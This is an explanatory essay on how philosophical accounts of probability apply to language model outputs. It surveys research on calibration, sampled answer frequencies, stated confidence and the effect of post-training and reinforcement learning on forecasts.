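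The base models come much closer, which suggests that post-training causes much of the bias. But this doesn't show that base models follow the chance in the prompt, because a model that couldn't predict the next digit would also spread its probability over all ten.

The failure has practical consequences. In another test, the prompt told a model to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of 1,024 requests and server D in 0.1%. An attacker who noticed this and targeted server D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model had followed the prompt.

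Models do much better when they are given a random number. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied 0.639 by 7, got about 4.5 and correctly chose the fifth colour. Over many such draws, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniform digits. They can use a random number to choose with the right probabilities, but can't reliably produce one themselves. None of these studies covers the newest models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

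### Popper's propensities

The 66% that Qwen3-8B gave to one digit is the kind of probability the propensity account describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property much like a person's habit, and that its probability of landing a certain way is such a property. Karl Popper, who developed the account in the 1950s, attributed the propensity to the whole set-up of die, box and throw. Popper's version suits a language model better, because the same network gives a digit a different probability when the prompt or temperature changes.

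Popper wanted to make sense of single events in quantum mechanics, such as the one-half probability that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years. Yet he first defined a propensity as the tendency of a repeatable experiment to produce an outcome with a certain long-run frequency. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that this definition requires a non-probabilistic connection between probabilities and frequencies, and that no such connection exists. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, although this is very unlikely.

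Ronald Giere, and Popper himself in later work, attached the propensity to the single trial instead. On Popper's early view, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land three in about a sixth of a long series of throws, whereas on Giere's it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land three on this throw. The single-trial version allows the lone radium atom to have a probability without an invented series. According to *Potentiality realism* (2023), propensities cause stable frequencies, so this version also offers an explanation of them. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that claims about single-trial propensities can't be tested.

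A language model is an unusually good case for Giere's account because anyone with access to the output distribution can read the strength of the tendency before the draw, then check it by repeating exactly the same set-up thousands of times.

The program that draws the token, however, usually gets its random numbers from a deterministic formula, and anyone who knew the formula's starting value, the seed, could predict the token. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write code to draw their numbers, the "random" results repeated, apparently because the system that ran the code started from the same seed each time. Many philosophers hold that a deterministic process has no propensities strictly between 0 and 1. On that view, a token likelihood of 0.66 is a propensity only of a set-up whose description doesn't specify the seed.

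### Why propensities don't run backwards

In 1985 Paul Humphreys argued that propensities can't be probabilities at all, because probabilities can be reversed and causes can't. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients are ill, and that a test comes out positive for 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the probability that a patient with a positive result is ill:

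$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The one-third probability that a patient who tests positive is ill makes sense as a frequency or a degree of belief. It doesn't make sense as a tendency. An ill patient has a tendency to test positive, but the positive result has no such tendency to come from an ill patient, because the patient was already ill or healthy before the test.

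In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, Humphreys restates his formal argument with a photon, a particle of light, that may hit a half-silvered mirror. If it does, it may pass through or bounce off. Suppose the photon's propensity to hit the mirror is 0.5. Later events can't change this propensity, so it should still be 0.5 given that the photon later passes through. But only a photon that hits the mirror can pass through it, so Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 1, which contradicts the 0.5.

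The philosopher Schwarz replies that each set-up has an ordinary probability function, within which we can define conditional probabilities. On this reading, the conditional probability of 1 is a ratio of two of the set-up's propensities and doesn't imply that the later event acts on the earlier one. *Propensities and pragmatism* concedes more, keeping propensities but dropping the claim that they are probabilities. Neither reply refutes Humphreys' main point, that a causal tendency runs in only one direction.

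The set-up has a propensity to produce "Yes" given the prompt, but the user wants the probability that the government will fall given the "Yes". The answer doesn't make the government fall, and a fall next spring can't have caused the answer, so the user, like the doctor, has to work back from a result. That requires two figures that the propensity to answer "Yes" to this one prompt doesn't provide: how common such falls are, and how often the model answers "Yes" when they do and don't happen.

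### Known chances and the Principal Principle

A propensity can still guide belief about the thing it is a propensity of. The philosopher David Lewis made this precise in 1980 with what he called the Principal Principle. If C is a reasonable initial credence and ch(A) is the objective chance of A, then in simplified form

$$C(A \mid ch(A) = x) = x$$

Someone who knows that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads should be 70% confident of heads. A run of tails should not change that confidence if the person is still sure of the chance, but a report from a reliable witness who saw the coin land should, and Lewis called such evidence inadmissible. For cases where the chance is uncertain, *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)* (2016) recommends the general method of averaging the possible chances, weighting each by its probability. For example, someone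 who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 70% chance of heads should be 60% confident of heads.

A language model can state the chance given in its prompt and still answer with a different frequency. Suppose the prompt says that a coin has a 70% chance of heads. If asked how likely heads is, the model writes 70%, as the Principal Principle requires. But if asked to flip the coin in a thousand separate requests, it may write "heads" every time, a sampled frequency of 100%. Five models almost certainly did this with the 70% coin. Such a model has failed to simulate the coin, but it has not violated the Principal Principle, which governs credences and not the frequency of answers. The written 70% is also weak evidence of the model's credence, since the model can copy it from the prompt.

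### From the coin to the government

The prompt, the network and the temperature together fix the chance of "Yes", which was 0.85 in the invented example. Whether a given draw produces "Yes" then depends only on the random number. Raising the temperature changes the 0.85 even though nothing has happened to the coalition, while the coalition's collapse during the draw wouldn't change it, because the news doesn't reach the network. The 0.85 is therefore a propensity of the machine, as it would be if the question were about a war or a court case.

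By the Principal Principle, someone who knows this propensity should be 85% confident that the machine will answer "Yes". Knowing it doesn't tell them how confident to be that the government will fall. If the government has a propensity to fall, that propensity belongs to the political situation, including the politicians and voters, and may differ from 85%, just as 70% described the coin while 100% described the models' answers.

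A defender of token likelihoods can accept all of this and still argue that they indicate an event's probability, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates a room's temperature. The height is a property of the thermometer, but it varies with the temperature because someone built the thermometer that way. Training might similarly make a model's propensity to give an answer track the event's probability, though the two would still be different things. There is some reason to expect this of base models, which learn to match frequencies in text.

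The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition for relying on such an instrument, which Bas van Fraassen formulated for experts. If P is a person's credence and q is the expert's probability, then q is an expert function for a family of propositions when, for every A in the family,

$$P(A \mid q(A) = x) = x$$

For a token likelihood, this means that the person should become 85% confident of the event when they learn that the machine gives "Yes" 0.85. That is reasonable if the machine's likelihoods are well calibrated on a family of questions that includes the one about the government. The likelihood must also stay the same when the options are reordered or the question is reworded, unless that changes what the question means. In the experiment with "up" and "left", a machine fails this requirement in a very simple case.

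The likelihood of a model's answer can be useful even if it doesn't equal the probability of the event, though. If events with a likelihood of 0.95 happen 70% of the time, a user can read 0.95 as 70%, just as they would correct a thermometer that runs a few degrees high. But this works only if different probabilities produce different likelihoods. If a model answers "heads" with a likelihood of 1 for coins that land heads 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, no correction can recover which coin it was asked about. A user could still be able to tell the three coins apart from the probabilities the model states.

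Even a model that meets the condition can lack recent information. If the prime minister resigned this morning and neither the training data nor the prompt mentions it, a user who has heard the news should not defer to the model's 0.85, however good its record.

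## Repeated answers before and after reinforcement learning

How often a model gives an answer can indicate how likely that answer is to be right only if training links the two. Next-token training appears to create this link for many factual questions, and some kinds of post-training remove it.

Researchers first saw both effects in multiple-choice tests. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models built at Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They gave each model a question with lettered options and read the probability it assigned to each letter. Because each answer is a single letter, this probability is also how often the model would give that letter when sampled at temperature 1. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, provided the prompt listed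 the options before the model answered. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

The researchers also asked models whether their own answers to open questions were true or false. Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and on short questions it separated right from wrong answers better if the model also saw several of its own attempts. In another experiment, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, before answering, what share would be right. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often far off, and mostly too low, on arithmetic, programming and story completion.

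OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and post-training significantly worsened this match. The two versions had the same average score on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found a similar mismatch in assistants trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 97% to 80%.

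### Grouping answers by meaning

A model asked for the capital of Australia may write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and no single token likelihood covers all three. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), at Apple, sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. For most mathematical answers, a program extracted the final result. For trivia, a second language model shortened each answer and decided which ones agreed. If $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes text $z$ in reply to question $x$, and $B(z)$ is the group that $z$ belongs to, the probability of group $k$ is

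$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z\mid x)$$

The share of the 50 answers in a group estimates this sum, so it is the sampled frequency counted by meaning.

The largest group of answers counts as the model's answer, and its share counts as the model's confidence. The model has *semantic calibration* if its answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise for other percentages. A model can meet this definition because its errors cancel out. Suppose a model answers "Yes" in 70% of runs on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and is right on 80% of those questions. On the other half, it answers "No" in 70% of runs and is right on 60%. The model is semantically calibrated because it is right on 70% of the whole set, although a 70% frequency of "Yes" should be read as an 80% probability.

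Choosing the largest group also makes the model look more confident than it is, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. If a model is equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No", the larger group will have on average 62% of the answers in ten runs and 56% in 50 runs. Choosing the answer from one batch of runs and measuring its share in another removes this bias. Wang and colleagues also point out that the share measures how much the answers agree, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

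### How next-token training can calibrate meanings

Next-token training doesn't group texts by meaning, so it is surprising that it should calibrate a model's probabilities for meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by considering how a miscalibrated model could lower its loss. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on its main answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its loss would fall if the probabilities of all the texts giving that answer were scaled down to total 60% and the rest were scaled up. The part of the log loss that depends on whether a text gives the main answer would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds any such improvement that is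 easy for the network to learn.

Whether it is easy depends on how well the network can predict its own answer, because the network writes one token at a time. Suppose half of its answers about Australia begin with "It's" and half with "The", and that 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second name Canberra, which makes 70% overall. To bring the total down to 60%, the network has to lower the probability of "It's" from 50% to about 45% before it has named any city. That requires internal estimates of the 90% and the 50%, which depend only on how its own sentence is likely to end, not on which city is actually the capital.

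The proof covers only the first step of this argument. Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker claims for the other two steps, which are that training finds easy improvements and that a model that can predict its own answers can easily make the adjustment. They therefore tested three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Post-training with a different objective may break that calibration, because the argument depends on log loss. Step-by-step reasoning may also break it, because a model often can't predict its answer to a hard problem until it has worked through it.

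### Testing the three predictions

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for models). Each prompt contained five examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics questions only, reasoning followed by an answer.

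Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they wrote a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the largest, whereas calibration improved with size in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. The table gives the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2. An error of 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy differ by roughly two percentage points.

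| Parameters | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, phrase | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 look too large to be overconfidence alone. To reach 0.947, a model has to give almost the same answer in every run and be wrong on about 95% of the problems. The 14-billion-parameter model should solve more problems than the 4-billion one. Models, especially Qwen models, sometimes wrote out their reasoning even though the prompt asked for a single word. The researchers discarded phrase answers that ran too long, so the remaining ones may be unrepresentative. The errors of about 0.5 for sentence answers are probably a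 better guide, though they are still more than fifteen times those of the base models.

Comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model isolates the cause better. The first was the base model. The second was trained further on example conversations, still with log loss. The third was then also trained with *direct preference optimization*, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in a pair. This method is closely related to reinforcement learning, and its objective is not a proper scoring rule. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. Turning a model into an assistant therefore need not ruin its calibration if the training keeps using log loss.

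When the base models reasoned, they erred in the opposite direction, towards too little confidence. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the runs was well below 100%. If each run has a 60% chance of reaching the right number and the mistakes are spread over many different numbers, the most common of 50 answers will almost always be right, but its share will be only about 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems.

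Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on was trained to give the model's own final answer to a GSM8K question immediately, with the same frequencies as the model itself. Where an add-on learned to do this well, the model was well calibrated. The clear failures were the reasoning runs and the smallest model when it wrote sentences. The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the test covered only fifteen combinations of model and answer style.

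Later results for post-trained reasoning models are more encouraging. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses, mainly to science and mathematics questions. For multiple-choice questions, instruction-tuned and reasoning models judged each option right or wrong in ten separate runs. The share of runs that agreed was well calibrated, even though many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter when they had to answer with only a letter.

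The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the table above, reasoning cuts the post-trained 8-billion-parameter model's error from 0.507 to 0.126, perhaps because different reasoning texts restore some of the variation that post-training removed. Müller and colleagues also left base models out of this experiment, so it can't show what post-training changed. One of their main measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, can be high even if a model is always 20 points too confident.

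### Matching and maximising

The reason the objective matters fits in two lines of algebra. Suppose a model has a credence $p$ that "Yes" is right and says "Yes" in a share $q$ of its runs. Its expected accuracy is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = (1-p) + q(2p-1)$$

If $p$ is above one half, this is highest at $q = 1$, as for the human forecaster who could answer only "Yes" or "No". The expected log loss is

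$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Its derivative is zero when $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which means $q = p$. For a credence of 0.7:

| Share of "Yes" answers | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.765 |
| 99% | 69.6% | 1.389 |
| 100% | 70% | infinite |

The same credence thus produces "Yes" in 70% of runs under one objective and in 100% under the other. A model trained to maximum accuracy would say "Yes" every time whether its credence was 51% or 99%, so its sampled frequency would show only whether the credence was above or below 50%. In general, a sampled frequency depends on the model's policy for answering as well as on any credence it has.

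Real training often stops short of this extreme, partly because many set-ups penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. If the starting frequency equals the credence and the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), the best $q$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1/3$, credences of 60%, 70% and 90% become frequencies of 73%, 89% and 99%. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 brings these back to 60%, 69% and 86%. This may be roughly why a single temperature worked on all three of Kadavath and colleagues' tests, although their reward was based on human preferences rather than correctness. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature can't fix.

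Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that leads to matching, where the model gives each answer as often as it believes that answer is right. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), the reward is the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) minus the probability the model gave to that answer. A model that says "Yes" with probability 0.7 gets a reward of 0.3 when "Yes" is right and −0.7 when it is wrong. If its credence in "Yes" is also 0.7, it expects a reward of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The expected reward for "No" is also zero, so by the model's own credence, training would not change the frequency on average. The average update under this reward is in the direction that reduces the Brier score.

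The usual reward for checkable problems is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3-8B, which was already post-trained. The model's average confidence rose, and a measure of its overconfidence on competition mathematics increased from 0.312 to 0.362. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used tasks like the coin flips. It took the difference between the parameters of a base Qwen2.5 model and those of its instruction-tuned version, and added increasing fractions of this difference to the base model. The larger the fraction, the further the sampled answers moved from the distribution specified in the prompt.

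### Rewarding agreement between runs

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) train the answer frequencies directly. An ordinary correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the model's wrong answers agree, so the model can learn to repeat one mistake until it looks certain. They sample eight answers per question and add a second reward for each answer, equal to the share of the other seven that agree with it if it is right, or disagree with it if it is wrong.

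They trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and three other question sets, computing confidence from how much 16 answers to each question varied in meaning. The table shows average expected calibration error.

| Model | Before | Correctness reward only | With agreement reward |
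|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Average accuracy was within two percentage points of that from training on correctness alone. The agreement reward doesn't work by itself, because a model can earn it by giving many different wrong answers. In a trial without the correctness reward, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%. The middle column also shows that the correctness reward did little further harm to these models' calibration, which was already poor.

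The method probably wouldn't help with yes-or-no forecasts, because all wrong answers are the same. Suppose again that a model answers "Yes" in a share $q$ of runs. If the event happens, a "Yes" run is right, and its reward is $q$, the share of runs with the same answer. A "No" run is wrong, and its reward is the share with a different answer, which is also $q$. If the event doesn't happen, both rewards are $1-q$. With a credence of $p$, the expected reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. This equals the expected accuracy and is highest when the model gives the same answer every time. Yu and colleagues tested the method on short-answer questions, most of which have many possible wrong answers, so incorrect runs can give different answers.

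### Questions whose answers don't exist yet

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory strictly covers only questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text. They argue that this text is so large and varied that a base model behaves as if it had been trained on question sets like TriviaQA. They expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions.

A base model that named Sydney too often as Australia's capital would have had a higher log loss whenever the training text gave Canberra, and training would have corrected it. Open forecasts have had no such correction, because no training text records, for instance, whether the government in our example fell before 1 July 2027.

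The training text contains old forecasting questions whose outcomes people later wrote about. A base model could learn from them how often shaky coalitions collapse, and this would carry over if future governments resemble past ones, which Roth and Tolbert's guarantee also assumes. But the text also contains predictions. Suppose columnists predict a collapse in 80% of their articles about shaky coalitions, and only 30% of those coalitions collapse. A base model that continues such an article should write "Yes" about 80% of the time. That frequency is well calibrated to what columnists write, but it is 50 percentage points too high as a forecast of collapse. A prompt that lists past questions with their outcomes might move the model towards 30%, but how far is an open question.

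The invented 92% for the government is even harder to justify, because it came from an assistant that reasoned before answering. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after either post-training or reasoning.

Existing forecasting studies mostly don't compare repeated answers before and after reinforcement learning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests five post-trained models on prediction-market questions. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) takes a single stated probability at temperature zero from each of four post-trained models. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses 287 questions dating from 1 July 2026, and each model forecasts each question once per setting. Without search, the best model scored 55.0 on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. With so little information, even perfectly calibrated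 frequencies from repeated sampling would barely distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports results separately for questions from before and after each model's training cutoff. Without search, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 67% before the cutoff to 57% after it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 77% to 72%. These figures measure only accuracy, and a less accurate model can still be well calibrated if its confidence also falls.

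None of these four studies compares repeated answers from a base model with events after its cutoff. Researchers could run this test on a downloadable base model and its post-trained version. They could sample 50 answers from each model to questions that have since resolved, with and without reasoning, and compare the answer frequencies with the outcomes.

Researchers could run part of the test on questions that are still open. The add-on experiment uses a model's answers but doesn't require knowing the correct ones, so it could show today whether a base model can predict its own distribution of answers about next year's governments. Researchers would still have to wait for the outcomes to find out whether those answers are right as often as the model gives them.

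## One answer scored two ways: stated confidence and token likelihood

Most comparisons of stated probabilities with token likelihoods use trivia or exam questions, because researchers can check the answers without waiting for an outcome. The results conflict on which measure better indicates whether an answer is right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason for the conflict. The likelihood of an answer depends so heavily on the text before it that changing the prompt can change which measure does better.

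### Three prompts for the same answer

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings. They first asked each model for a short guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was right. For each question, they then kept the guess, its stated probability, and whether it was correct fixed. They varied only the text before the guess and computed the likelihood the model assigned to the guess after each text.

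The researchers took the geometric mean of the token probabilities because some guesses have more tokens than others. If the two tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the token likelihood is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

In the bare context, the user's message contained the question and the word "Answer:", and the model's reply began with the guess. In the second context, "Answer:" came at the start of the reply instead. The third context used the full prompt that had produced the guess, including its request for a probability, and the reply began with "Guess:".

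Kim and Kang scored both readings by expected calibration error and by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table shows averages over the 20 settings.

| Reading | Mean token likelihood | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, bare context | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
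| Likelihood, reply begins "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Likelihood, full prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 | 0.433 |

The same guesses were about five times as likely after the full prompt as after the bare question, and their ranking also changed. AUROC rose in all 20 settings, and its average went from well below the figure for stated confidence to slightly above it. Multiplying every likelihood by five would have left AUROC at 0.568, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

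The calibration errors were nearly equal, at 0.309 and 0.308, but the likelihood was mostly too low in the bare context and too high after the full prompt. Which prompt gives better calibration therefore depends on how hard the questions are. If a model is right 70% of the time, the full prompt's typical likelihood of 0.73 is much closer to its accuracy than the bare context's 0.15, but 0.15 is closer if the model is right 30% of the time.

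Switching from the bare context to the full prompt changed which reading had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 settings. By AUROC, the better reading changed in 13 settings, though only 8 of those changes exceeded statistical noise. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

Most of the improvement in ranking came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it to the plain question raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while asking for a probability added nothing or slightly lowered AUROC. This is probably because an assistant normally answers a plain question with a sentence. "Canberra" is then an unlikely first word even if the model would go on to name Canberra, so the likelihood partly measures whether the guess has the expected form. The effect was weaker and less consistent in base models, which fits this explanation,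 but these models often did not follow the requested format, and many of their answers had to be dropped.

### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

Stated confidence has a similar weakness. In another test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, they compared the main form with the first alternative listed. The models stated 11 percentage points more confidence in the main form, although both were correct. The models also tended to write the main form when they produced the answer themselves.

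The researchers then compared the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, taken from another model's mistakes. The correct answer got only 5.6 points more confidence on average. Its confidence was higher than the wrong answer's in about a third of the pairs, the same in 46%, and lower in 22%. When they used the first alternative form of the correct answer on TriviaQA, the wrong answer got 2 points more. The models did distinguish absurd answers, such as one taken from a different question, and gave them 18% on average.

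When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it stated about as much confidence in its own answer as in the correct one. The AUROC of 0.702 was measured on the models' own answers, so it doesn't show that a model can judge answers from other sources.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Three earlier studies of now-obsolete models are often cited for opposite conclusions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) favoured stated probabilities. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.068, against 0.140 for what the researchers called the model's conditional probability. Most of the models did not provide token likelihoods, so the researchers estimated conditional probability from ten sampled answers. They therefore compared stated probabilities with sampled frequencies.

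Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, made a similar comparison and favoured agreement between samples. They had GPT-3.5 reason before answering and took five samples per question. Agreement had an average AUROC of 0.730, against 0.564 for a confidence stated once after reasoning, and a lower calibration error, at 0.187 against 0.250. When they asked the model for several guesses with a probability for each, as Tian and colleagues had, the stated probabilities were slightly better calibrated than agreement, with an error of 0.178, but still ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.652.

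The choice of metric can therefore produce much of the disagreement. In an extreme case, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school word problems and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its stated confidence was no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Only the third study used token likelihoods for its main comparison. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They also classified an answer as confident if its average token likelihood passed a threshold, which they tuned on a fifth of the questions. For Llama 2, the likelihood-based classification matched whether the answer was correct on 73% of the remaining questions, compared with 45% for the model's stated certainty.

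That comparison makes the likelihood look better than it should. Its threshold was tuned, while the model's stated confidence was not, and even the tuned threshold did little better than labelling every answer "uncertain". That label would have been right for 70% of the questions, because Llama 2 answered only 30% correctly. The evidence for the likelihood is stronger with ChatGPT, where the threshold was right for 67% of questions and giving every answer the same label would have been right for 58%.

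Kim and Kang's result is most relevant to this third study, in which Ni and colleagues read the likelihoods after a prompt that asked for a brief answer and a statement of certainty. That prompt was much like the full prompt that favoured the likelihood in Kim and Kang's experiment. After a bare question, the comparison might have gone the other way. The result doesn't explain the difference between Tian and Xiong, whose main comparisons used samples. Xiong and colleagues also ran a side comparison with methods that use model internals, and called the gap narrow, citing AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.605. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the prompt moved the likelihood's AUROC by more than twice that gap.

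Across questions, a model's stated confidence is also only loosely related to the likelihood of its answer's tokens, so a stated 70% is not simply that likelihood rounded. Ni and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.38. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the likelihoods of the answer tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence.

### The likelihood of "Yes" and the likelihood of "70"

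The likelihood of "Yes" is separate from the likelihood of "70" in a stated forecast, which is only the chance that the model writes that number. *ConfTuner* (2025) calculates the likelihoods of such numbers by taking the scores of the tokens 0 to 100 after "Confidence:" and rescaling them to sum to 1.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) measures confidence on forecasting questions in two ways, with a stated score from 1 to 10 and with the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer. That average is arithmetic, so tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would give 0.65, whereas Kim and Kang's geometric mean would give 0.6. The paper's average measures confidence in whichever answer the model gave, so a high value after "No" means the model is confident that the event won't happen.

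Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, apply the likelihood-weighted average, described earlier for single digits, to forecasts of future events. If $P_i$ is a candidate probability and $\ell_i$ is the likelihood of its token, the forecast is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i P_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}$$

Suppose that for the government question the likelihoods are 0.40 for "70", 0.35 for "65" and 0.20 for "60", and that the remaining 0.05 is on tokens the company doesn't report. Then

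$$\hat{P} = \frac{0.40 \times 70 + 0.35 \times 65 + 0.20 \times 60}{0.95} \approx 66$$

This matches the average stated probability in the invented example. Soru and Marshall also calculate the weighted standard deviation of the candidates, here about 4 points, and call it the uncertainty of the forecast. The standard deviation measures how much the written number would vary. A model that always wrote "50" would have a standard deviation of zero, even though 50% is the least certain forecast possible.

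They tested the method on events that their own system had proposed in February 2024, and checked the outcomes that October. The full system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 test events. GPT-4o, the model inside the system, scored 0.236 alone, and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. But the system also searched for news and corrected its forecasts with a function fitted to the outcomes of other events, so the weighting may account for little of the gain.

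In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, weighting the digits of Qwen3-32B's stated confidence by their likelihood raised its average AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670 and barely changed its calibration error, from 0.235 to 0.234. The main benefit was finer distinctions between confidence levels, which make it easier to set a cut-off. Without weighting, the model wrote only eight different confidence values when labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and it wrote exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. With weighting, there were at least 630 different values on every dataset.

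Weighting can't remove a model's general tendency to produce some numbers more often than others. Pratt and colleagues considered using the likelihoods of tokens such as "5%" and "10%" for their forecasts, but decided against it partly because "10%" is more common in text than "11%". A model may assign "70" a higher likelihood than "67" for the same reason, which would skew the weighted average.

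### Choosing diapers and stating the chances

A trivia question has one right answer, so it can't show whether a stated 45% is better than a stated 55%. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared stated probabilities with the frequency of the model's own choices, which can take any value between 0 and 1. They told GPT-4o that it was in a shop and could buy Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers or neither. Huggies cost 30 cents each, and Pampers cost between 25 and 40 cents. The model chose 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices.

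Below 30 cents, the model almost always chose Pampers. The share fell to about half at 34 cents and generally declined as the price rose. In a parallel study, Sun and Zhang asked the model for the probability of buying each option instead of asking it to choose. The stated probability of buying Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% at every price, including 25 cents, where the model had chosen Pampers nearly every time.

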